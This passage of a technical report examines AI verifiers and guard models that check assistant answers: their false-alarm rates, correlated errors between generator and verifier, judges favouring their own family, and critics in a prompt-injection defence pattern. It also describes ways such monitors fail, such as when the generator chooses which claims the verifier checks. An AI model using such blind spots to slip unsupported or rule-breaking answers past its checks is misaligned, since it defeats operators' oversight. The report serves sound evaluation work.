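On WiCE, GauntletScore is the stricter of the two and pays for it. In a sample of its errors there, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or refused a claim over a trivial missing detail. (AI agents read that sample, and no person checked their reading.)

Verifiers with similar overall scores also made different errors in other comparisons. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, Jev and GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of each other, but Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 28. Godbole and Jia found a larger difference on ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions with model-written answers. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but with the two rates nearly reversed.

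An operator choosing a verifier therefore needs both rates, preferably measured on the kind of text it will check. A law firm might accept many false alarms to avoid one invented precedent, while a shop's customers will soon be annoyed if its AI assistant keeps withholding good answers.

### How many flags are right?

The two rates start from claims whose labels are known. Someone looking at a flagged claim has to reason in the other direction and ask how likely it is that the claim really is unsupported. That depends on how common unsupported claims are. Let π be the share of claims that are unsupported, k the share of supported claims kept and c the share of unsupported claims caught. Then

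share of flags that are right = π·c / (π·c + (1 − π)·(1 − k))

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are unsupported. At GauntletScore's average rates, the verifier catches 77.2% of the unsupported claims, or about 39, and misses 11. It also wrongly flags 18.1% of the 950 supported claims, or about 172. Only 39 of its 211 flags, roughly 18%, are correct.

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Verifier | Caught | Sound claims flagged | Flags that are right |
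|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GauntletScore | 15 | 177 | 8% |
| 20 | Reader A | 13 | 107 | 11% |
| 50 | GauntletScore | 39 | 172 | 18% |
| 50 | Reader A | 33 | 104 | 24% |
| 200 | GauntletScore | 154 | 145 | 52% |
| 200 | Reader A | 133 | 87 | 60% |

A flag is therefore less likely to be right when the generator is better. Good generators may well have error rates at or below the one in the top row of this table. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard for 22 October 2026, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Those rates count summaries rather than individual claims. If every summary makes ten claims, and 10% of summaries contain one unsupported claim, only 1% of all claims are unsupported. At GauntletScore's rates, about one flag in 24 would then be right.

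*HALLMARK* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to models that check citations. If 2% of citations are bad, between one in ten and one in six of the citations flagged by the most precise models are bad. For some open-weight models, the share is only one in 39 to one in 35.

Checking is still useful under these conditions. In the example with 50 unsupported claims, about 790 claims pass and 11 of those are unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims falls from 5% to 1.4%. However, the verifier also rejects about 170 supported claims.

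Average rates may also be too pessimistic for a particular use. RAGTruth is probably the closest of the 11 datasets to a typical document assistant, and 7.8% of its claims are unsupported. GauntletScore's rates on that dataset imply that about a third of its flags were right and that it missed about 117 unsupported claims. Just under half of Reader A's flags were right, but it missed about 268 unsupported claims.

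If any flag blocks the answer, false alarms add up, as in the earlier example of an answer with 20 claims. At GauntletScore's average rate, and again assuming independent errors, a fully supported answer with ten claims passes with probability

0.819^10 ≈ 0.14

so the system would withhold about 86% of perfectly good ten-claim answers. With Reader A's rate the figure is 0.891^10, and about 32% would pass. For nine in ten such answers to pass, the verifier would have to keep about 99% of supported claims.

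Errors probably aren't independent. A verifier that wrongly flags one heavily paraphrased sentence is more likely to wrongly flag the next, so false alarms cluster in some answers and more of the others pass. The true pass rate is therefore likely to be higher than 14%, but it would have to be much higher before an operator could let every flag block an answer.

### Where verifiers do worst

AggreFact-CNN pairs news articles with summaries and treats each whole summary, about three sentences on average, as one claim. A typical unsupported summary is right except for one detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and Reader A caught 21. Most of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were swapped sides or wrong times or quantities, and one was a writer whom the article never names.

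GauntletScore was right on 15 summaries that Reader A got wrong. In eight of them, reading the summary one sentence at a time had isolated the bad detail. *MiniCheck* found no benefit in splitting single sentences into facts, but these cases suggest that splitting a paragraph into sentences helps. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy on this dataset is 76.45, with a 95% interval of 69.8 to 83.0. The estimate is imprecise because the dataset has only 57 unsupported summaries.

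ExpertQA is even harder. The leading systems score between 59.0 and 60.6 on it, and GauntletScore gets 59.98. Guessing scores 50, so even the best verifiers do only a little better than guessing.

Verifiers are also less accurate on long sources. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 for documents under 200 words and 74.7 for documents of 800 words or more. Some verifiers make this worse by splitting documents into chunks. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with and without chunking, and looked at claims whose wording matched the full document better than any single chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from "supported" to "unsupported". Changes in the other direction were consistently below 5%.

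The claims that matter most to the user may also be harder than average to verify. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same holds for customer service, a verifier would be less reliable on the length of the warranty a customer asked about than on added advice to keep the receipt. The study's labels record whether a claim is factual, judged against preselected web sources, so the result may not apply exactly to checks against retrieved passages.

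### Some of the errors are in the labels

A verifier's measured error rate includes cases in which the verifier was right and the annotator was wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate these cases from real verifier errors. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models judge each one and explain the verdict. Two human annotators then inspected each of the 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the label and its explanation passed three further automated checks.

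The annotators found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%), for which careful readers could defend either verdict. Only 68 of the 344 examples were clear errors by the verifier.

Cleaning the data changed the rankings by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Before the cleaning, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was second with 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with 72.7. Afterwards, o1 was second with 85.4 and MiniCheck was fifth with 81.2.

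These percentages don't apply directly to the full benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues removed vague claims and balanced the labels before looking for label errors. The annotators also saw only cases in which a model disagreed with the label, so scores were bound to rise. A wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in.

The figures still give a rough upper limit on scores. If 6.7% of labels are wrong and a perfect verifier matches the label on half of the ambiguous 9.1%, it will agree with about 89% of the labels. The leading systems score around 79, about 10 points below that limit.

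The label problems are also most common in the datasets where verifiers appear to do worst. Of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets, ExpertQA, AggreFact-CNN and TofuEval-MediaS (a set of dialogue summaries) had the most ambiguous examples in Seo and colleagues' sample, and the leading systems' scores are lowest on average on the same three. After the cleaning, the number of unsupported examples fell from 50 to 29 in ExpertQA and from 47 to 21 in AggreFact-CNN. Some of the 24 summaries labeled bad that GauntletScore missed may therefore not have been bad.

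### When experts disagree about support

A disputed label can also reflect a real disagreement about what counts as support. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from such cases. It contains summaries by ten language models, based on articles chosen because popular verifiers often disagreed on them. Eleven people, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked the unsupported text. No verifier scored above 58% balanced accuracy, partly because the cases were chosen for disagreement among verifiers. The researchers warn that the results don't describe ordinary summaries.

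The annotators sorted the problems into three groups. An "unwanted" addition contradicts the article or has no basis in the article or in fact. A "benign" addition isn't in the article but follows from common knowledge or common sense, and a reader might welcome it. A "questionable" addition could be judged either unwanted or benign. When the annotators worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, agreement was reasonably good for clear cases but remained low for benign and questionable ones.

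The definition used can change how generators rank. Among the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate when only unwanted additions counted. It tied for seventh when all three groups counted, because many of its summaries contained benign additions. An operator who wants helpful background would therefore rank the models differently from one who wants nothing beyond the document.

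One way to convey a definition is to give the verifier examples. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this with FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Before judging a summary, a language model reads other summaries of the same article that experts have annotated. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and nine annotated summaries per article, balanced accuracy on FaithBench reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples.

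The 84.0% applies only to summaries that experts had labelled unwanted or consistent. FaithJudge was much less predictable on the 84 benign summaries, passing 50 and flagging 34. FaithJudge also needs people to annotate several outputs for each source, which is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles. A company whose assistant retrieves new passages for every question can't do that. General examples don't require annotating each source. Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples from other material in the prompt, and nearly every general model improved.

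### The types of error that get through

Five types of problem often get past a verifier. The examples below are invented, and extend the warranty case.

| Type | Passages | Answer | Is passing it a verifier error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped entities | "The maker handles repairs and the shop handles refunds." | "The shop handles repairs." | Yes |
| Changed number | "The warranty runs for two years." | "The warranty runs for three years." | Yes, though people dispute rounded figures |
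| Several-step inference | "The warranty runs for two years." The customer's receipt has the date 3 March 2024. | "Your warranty is still valid in May 2026." | Yes |
| Added background knowledge | "The warranty does not cover damage from limescale." | "The warranty does not cover limescale, which hard water leaves behind." | Disputed |
| Misleading omission | The warranty runs for two years but excludes limescale damage. | "The warranty runs for two years," in reply to a customer whose machine has limescale damage. | No, because the claim is supported |

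A claim that swaps two names still shares almost all its words with the passage, and verifiers seem to rely on shared words more than they should. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also tended to reject supported claims with little overlap, so they favor generators that copy their sources over those that rephrase them.

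Of the 68 clear verifier errors in a study by Seo and colleagues, 47.1% involved small details that the verifier overlooked, such as the word "youngest" in a claim about somebody's youngest son. Another 36.8% involved misread evidence. In one example, an article describes a photographer creeping up on a lion and calls the lion "the hunter". The sound of the camera alerts the lion to the photographer's presence, but the claim said it alerted the lion to "the hunter's presence". The verifier, o3-mini, took "the hunter" to mean the photographer and passed the claim.

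**Changed numbers.** Ordinary software can compare figures, but a mismatch is weak evidence of an error. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source. On the test set, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. These counts don't show whether the rule improves balanced accuracy, because supported claims are far more common in the benchmark.

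Verifiers also make arithmetic mistakes. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, 5 of 14 vaccinated volunteers and all 6 in the placebo group caught malaria. The claim correctly gave the difference between the infection rates as 0.643, but GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated volunteers, calculated 0.615 and rejected the claim. The annotators classed another claim, that the average American man weighs "around 198 pounds", as ambiguous because the document gives 197.9. A verifier can't settle such cases unless its operator has decided how much rounding is acceptable.

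Small verifiers are particularly weak at **inferences that take several steps**. Seo and colleagues included two datasets that require complex reasoning: CoverBench, which has many tables and other structured documents, and Hover, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. MiniCheck scored 59.3 on CoverBench and 74.9 on Hover, while o1, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 75.1 and 85.3. The gap was only about three points on the simpler LLM-AggreFact material.

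Training can close part of the gap. The researchers generated 25,200 examples that require several steps and added them to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover.

Larger models can still infer too much. In the same study, o3-mini checked a claim that a council had approved a motion unanimously. The transcript records that the "motion carries", and nobody in it objects, so o3-mini accepted the claim as supported. This was an error, because a motion can carry without a unanimous vote.

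**Added background knowledge.** Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models from 2024 to list every unsupported statement in a set of news summaries. The best model's F1 was 0.67. The researchers then examined 150 errors that each model had missed. For all four models, the most common type was a correct fact that wasn't in the source. For example, an article says a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's name, Ryugu.

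Verifiers probably miss correct but unsupported additions because they learned those facts in training and treat them as supported. To test this, annotators replaced the correct additions with similar but false ones, such as one naming a different asteroid. The source supported neither version, so a verifier that used only the source should have missed both equally often. Instead, the models caught 88.1% of the false versions of facts they had missed when true, which shows that they were partly judging whether a claim was true rather than whether the source supported it.

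Under Do Rosario and Atef's strict definition, passing the name Ryugu is an error. Under FaithBench's more relaxed one, the name might be a benign addition. Many readers won't mind, but an auditor who needs a source for every statement will. Passing unsupported details is also risky when the verifier's knowledge is out of date. It might pass an old warranty term that was in its training data but isn't in the retrieved context.

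**Misleading omission.** In the last row of the table, the answer's only claim is true and supported, but the answer will still mislead the customer. LLM-AggreFact labels only whether the documents support each claim, so a verifier that passes this answer is correct by the benchmark's standard. Catching the omission requires a different check that compares the customer's situation with everything relevant in the passages.

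Asking the verifier to look for omissions as well might cause more trouble than it prevents, because a summary has to leave things out and most omissions do no harm. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told their models to check only the statements in the summary, but the models still often flagged it for leaving something out. This and failing to recognise valid deductions were the two most common causes of false alarms.

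Sometimes, though, an omission makes a claim false. "All repairs are free for two years" contradicts passage 3 because it leaves out the limescale exclusion, so a verifier that passes this sentence has made an error.

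## Does the verifier have to be a different model?

The easiest verifier to set up is the generator itself. The operator sends the finished answer and the passages back to the same model with an instruction to check each claim. However, the model may repeat mistakes it made while writing. A different model catches more mistakes in most experiments that compare the two, but the gain is limited because models from different companies share many of their errors. Changing the verifier's instructions, or the material it receives, can matter as much as changing the model.

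### What "independent" can mean

A check can be independent of the answer in at least four ways. For the warranty answer, they would look like this:

- Different weights (the numbers a model learns in training): another company's model checks the answer.
- A fresh session: the same model checks the answer in a new conversation, where it can't see how it arrived at that answer.
- Different evidence: the verifier runs its own search, or reads the maker's full warranty terms instead of the three passages.
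- Different instructions: the generator's prompt asks for a helpful reply, while the verifier's prompt tells it to reject any detail that the passages lack.

An operator can have any one of these without the others. Another company's model in a fresh session still reads the same passages as the generator, so a false forum post among them can mislead both models.

### Why it matters when errors coincide

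Suppose the generator writes 1,000 claims and 200 of them are unsupported, an error rate of 20%. The verifier also gets 20% of its verdicts wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the claims divide like this:

| | Verifier is right | Verifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | 640 passed | 160 wrongly flagged |
| Unsupported claim | 160 caught | 40 passed to the customer |

If the generator and the verifier each err on 20% of 1,000 claims, and their errors are independent, the customer sees an unsupported claim only when both err, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of claims. If the verifier instead errs on exactly the claims that the generator got wrong, it passes all 200 of them. Then 20% of the claims that reach the customer are unsupported, the same share as without the check. The verifier is still right on 80% of claims, because it correctly passes the 800 supported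 ones.

Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation φ between the two models' errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If g is the generator's error rate and v the verifier's, then

P(both wrong) = g·v + φ·√(g(1 − g) · v(1 − v))

With both rates at 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16φ.

| Correlation of errors | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged |
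|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 160 | 40 (4%) | 160 |
| φ = 0.39 | 97 | 103 (10%) | 97 |
| φ = 1 | 0 | 200 (20%) | 0 |

The middle row uses the average correlation between pairs of models judging the same texts, which Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. This value is only an illustration, because a generator and a verifier do different jobs and their errors may be more or less correlated than those of two judges.

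The verifier's overall accuracy is 80% in every row, so that figure can't show how useful the check is. An operator has to test the verifier on claims from the generator it will check.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

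When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models were also more likely to do this, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. A different model name is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will make different errors, and this problem may get worse as models improve.

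The 60% can't be used as φ in the formula above because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The models also answered from memory, with no document to consult.

Kohli's experiment is closer to what a verifier does. Nine models from seven families read pairs of short texts and labelled each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

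A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation φ,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

so the nine models are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On a similar dataset, the vote did clearly worse than the best model, 77.7% against 84.2%. (GauntletScore's three models, likewise, scored less than two points above one of its readers working alone.)

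As in the verifier benchmarks, some of these shared errors may come from disputed labels. A third of the pairs were the ones annotators disagreed on most, and the "correct" label for those pairs might reflect only a slim majority.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers. Even so, the ten together provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point of training) didn't eliminate the shared errors.

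Despite this overlap, a verifier from a different model family is usually the better choice. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions on nine benchmarks, mostly mathematics, logic and exam questions. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family. Even when the verifier and solver came from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's.

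### Song's comparison of reviewers

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, directly compared review by the same model in a fresh session with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Every piece was reviewed three times in each of ten set-ups, making 900 reviews. In some set-ups, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In others, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

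One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a different model from Claude, but its reviews scored an average F1 of 24.0%, against 28.6% for Claude's own fresh-session reviews. An operator who replaces a strong self-check with a cheap outside model could get a worse verifier.

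The fresh session made little difference. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a gap that wasn't statistically significant. A repeat review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

The kind of material also mattered. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on its own code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much worse on the tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). About 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer said that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A verifier in a retrieval system could make the same mistake about a product launched after its training, although a passage describing the product should help prevent it.

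These results have large caveats for retrieval systems. The reviewers were looking for faults in code, tutorials and scripts, not comparing retrieved answers with passages. The headline comparison used one of Claude's best runs, since its three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Song also treats the records of Claude's reviews as unverified, because there is no raw output to check them against. A small side test on 12 news articles was closer to fact-checking. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0% of the errors there, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.4 alone, but the combined figure pools six reviews per article and the other only three.

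### Judges that favour their own family

Another reason to use a different model is that models acting as judges tend to prefer text from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four open-weight families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges from each family chose which of two answers was better in 9,312 trials, and no judge saw its own output.

A judge's bias toward answers from its own model family is easy to mismeasure. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 percentage points more support than other answers, partly because the Qwen answers were better. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen answers got 7.6 points more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

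The most likely explanation for judges' preference for their own model family's answers is familiarity. The probability they assigned to each token was about twice as high for those answers as for answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the preference by 61%, although the researchers don't claim that familiarity causes it.

Not all models favor their own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own output too generously, while some older Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B scored its own too harshly. Both studies measured general quality, so neither shows how often a verifier passes an unsupported claim because the wording is familiar.

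*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models judging whether answers were grounded in a document rated their own outputs 3.23% higher, on average, than those of other models. In Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, and must answer from the document alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge whether the whole answer is grounded. The model's score is the share of its answers that a judge accepts, averaged across the three judges.

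Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge gives its own model a bonus of 3.23 points and the other two give none, the average still includes a bonus of about 1.1 points. A company with no model on the panel gets no bonus. When Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) updated the benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, they kept the averaging for the same reason but cut the panel to two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

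Differences in strictness between verifiers were much larger than the bias. On the public half of the original benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 71.7% of its own answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 79.2% of the same answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 86.7%. GPT-4o accepted the fewest because it was the strictest verifier on nearly everything. An operator who switches verifiers to avoid a three-point bias may therefore unintentionally change the acceptance rate by 15 points.

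Instructions made an even bigger difference. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts with each judge on 402 human-labelled answers. One prompt asked for a single verdict on the whole answer, while another told the judge to label each sentence, quote the supporting text and be very strict. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the error rates they report.

| Judge | One verdict on the whole answer | Strict label for every sentence |
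|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 65% |

With the same prompt, the best and worst judges were about 10 points apart. Changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 23 points and Gemini's by 19. The share of ungrounded answers GPT-4o caught rose from 6% to 68%, but the share of grounded answers it rejected also rose, from 1% to 17%. These models are old and the set contained few ungrounded answers, so the exact figures won't carry over to current verifiers. The results still suggest trying a better prompt before paying for a second vendor.

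### Does agreement make an answer more accurate?

Some systems have two models answer a question separately and accept an answer only if both reach it, much as CaLM does with its large and small models. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) tested this on reasoning problems. Two models solved each problem separately, and a third accepted the result if they agreed.

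Before this step, 48.7% of a single model's answers were correct. The agreement check accepted 47.4%, so it brought no gain in accuracy. The paper instead presents agreement as a way to estimate confidence when no answer key exists, because the two percentages are close. That argument is weak, since two models could agree on 47.4% of the problems and be wrong about many of them. An operator needs to know what share of the agreed answers are right. In the same study, taking the most common of six answers from one model, sampled with some randomness, gave 64.9% correct, so asking one model repeatedly did more for accuracy than asking two models once.

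Kohli reports that when all nine judges gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all pairs. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that a label is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent. Nine independent judges of that quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. A system could use disagreement to decide which answers a person should read, as long as nobody treats agreement as proof.

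### Is a second opinion verification?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop asking large language models to verify large language*, objects to using one language model to check another. When a second model approves an answer with citations, the user has a second opinion but may not have verification, because the second model can misread a source, accept an invented citation or repeat the first model's assumptions. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) similarly argues that another language model is external to the generator but not independent of it, because similar processes produce both models' errors.

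The forum post recommends ordinary software for questions with exact answers, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document, and a model for questions that need judgement. Software alone isn't enough. In the post's own simulation, a rule-based checker rejected none of the genuine citations but only 19 of about 52 fabricated ones.

The best reply to the objection is that comparing a claim with a text is a narrower task than answering a question, since the verifier needn't know the maker's terms beforehand. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped less with factual questions than with mathematics and logic, because checking a fact from memory requires the same knowledge as stating it. A retrieved passage provides that knowledge, so two models with the same gap in their training can still check each other's work on that point.

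This reply has limits. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same problems. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit criteria improved their accuracy, which fits the effect of the stricter FACTS prompt. The tasks were reasoning and programming, so the findings may not hold for checks against a document. But Kohli's judges were given the text, and their errors still coincided. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also showed, using true facts that were missing from the source, that verifiers draw on memory when they shouldn't. When they do, the training that the generator and verifier share matters again.

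One model's approval doesn't establish that the sources support an answer, but it still has some value. An operator can measure the verifier's error rates on labelled claims and learn roughly how far to trust its approvals.

### What the verifier receives

Even a checker that shares none of the generator's weaknesses can fail if it receives the wrong material. Yin built a system in which a language model broke mathematics problems into parts and solved them, and ordinary algebra software checked the results. The software passed all 42 of its own tests. But on 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model alone got all 20 right every time.

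Yin traced the verification failures to the checker's inputs. Sometimes the language model had split the problem wrongly, so the software correctly checked the wrong subproblem. Sometimes the software was never given the final answer, which had changed after the individual steps passed. And sometimes the model under test had written the condition to check. In one problem the correct answer was "0 or 2", but the model proposed only 2. The software confirmed that 2 satisfied the equation and passed the answer, because it had not been set up to check for missing solutions.

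The study is small, uses one family of language models and doesn't cover citation checks in retrieval systems, but the same failures could easily occur there. If the generator lists its own claims for the verifier, it may leave out the one about resale, and the verifier will pass the other two. If a later step rewrites the checked answer in a friendlier tone, "two years from the date of purchase" may become "two years from delivery" after the check is over. If the generator supplies its own paraphrase of passage 1 as evidence, the verifier may be checking a mistaken claim against a mistaken paraphrase.

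A verifier from another company would miss all three errors. The remedy is for software to send the verifier the exact text the customer will see and the original passages straight from the retriever, and to keep the generator from choosing which claims to check.

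## How does a second model check an answer for policy violations?

A grounded answer can still break the operator's rules. Suppose the espresso-machine maker's document collection includes a staff memo: "Dealers may offer long-standing customers 20% off a warranty extension." The maker's policy forbids the assistant to mention internal discounts. A customer asks what an extension costs, the retriever returns the memo, and the generator repeats the offer. A grounding check passes that claim because the memo supports it, but a policy check should block it. The sentence about resale in the original warranty answer has the opposite problem, since it breaks no rule but isn't supported by any passage.

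An answer about something the rules don't mention usually passes the policy check, whereas a claim about something the passages don't mention fails the grounding check. The exceptions are policies that list what the assistant may do. Under the rule "Answer only questions about our own machines", a cheesecake recipe is a violation even though the policy never mentions baking.

A claim needs only one good passage to count as supported, and an answer needs to break only one rule to fail. Let V(r_i, A) be 1 if answer A breaks rule r_i and 0 if it doesn't. With rules r_1 to r_K, the answer passes only if

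max_i V(r_i, A) = 0

Each extra rule adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra claim does in a strict grounding check. The verifier also can't check some rules claim by claim. For example, an answer breaks the rule "Always state that prices exclude tax" by omitting that statement, so the verifier has to read the whole answer.

### Generator and critic

Red Hat's *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions* describes a common arrangement in which a generator proposes a reply or an action, and a second model, the critic, checks it for policy violations, exposed data and unsafe actions. The critic can block the proposal, revise it, return it to the generator or send it to a person. Operators can tune the critic to be conservative and have it output structured decisions, such as "deny" with a reason category, which auditors can review later. Red Hat calls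 this a dual LLM pattern, but it differs from Willison's design of the same name.

A critic that rewrites the answer is no longer only a verifier, and its new text also needs checking. It can remain a verifier by returning the answer to the generator with an explanation. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *DynaGuard*. When their guard model, also called DynaGuard, explained each violation it found and Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, tried again, Ministral's score on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guard models brought no improvement in the same role, probably because the instructions were unrelated to the harms they were trained to find.

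### Guards with fixed categories

Most guard models are classifiers trained to detect a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm, and they do this fairly well. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a mean F1 of 84.9 out of 100 for its own model and 84.5 for Qwen3Guard, across harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

These lists mostly leave out a company's own rules. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which was liable for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. To test guards on such rules, they built DynaBench, whose policies contain rules like "Do not give discounts". Its 543 test conversations have a median of ten rules each, and none of those rules appear in the training data.

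| Model | Mean F1 on six safety tests | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

Llama Guard did badly even though the researchers added a "Policy Violations" category for it. A possible explanation, from *SingGuard* (2026), is that these guards learn a shortcut from surface features of the text to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. An experiment by Hoover and colleagues is consistent with this. Training Qwen3-4B on safety data alone raised its F1 on a safety test from 41.0 to 79.6, but on DynaBench only from 26.7 to 33.3. Training it on DynaBench's training set raised the DynaBench score to 75.4.

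Some guards combine fixed categories with written rules. IBM's Granite Guardian has preset criteria for harms and groundedness, and also accepts a criterion that the operator writes in a sentence. IBM warns that custom criteria need testing. The model ranked in the top three on LLM-AggreFact in October 2025, but that result is evidence only about how well it checks grounding. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which a written policy can adjust the built-in categories at the time of use.

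### Models that read a written policy

A second model can read the operator's policy along with each answer, so that changing a rule means editing a document instead of retraining a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

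*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with unfamiliar policies. It has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditional rules, and the third restates everything in invented terms that a model can't know from training. The table shows how often each model listed exactly the rules the conversation broke.

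| Model | What it judged | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
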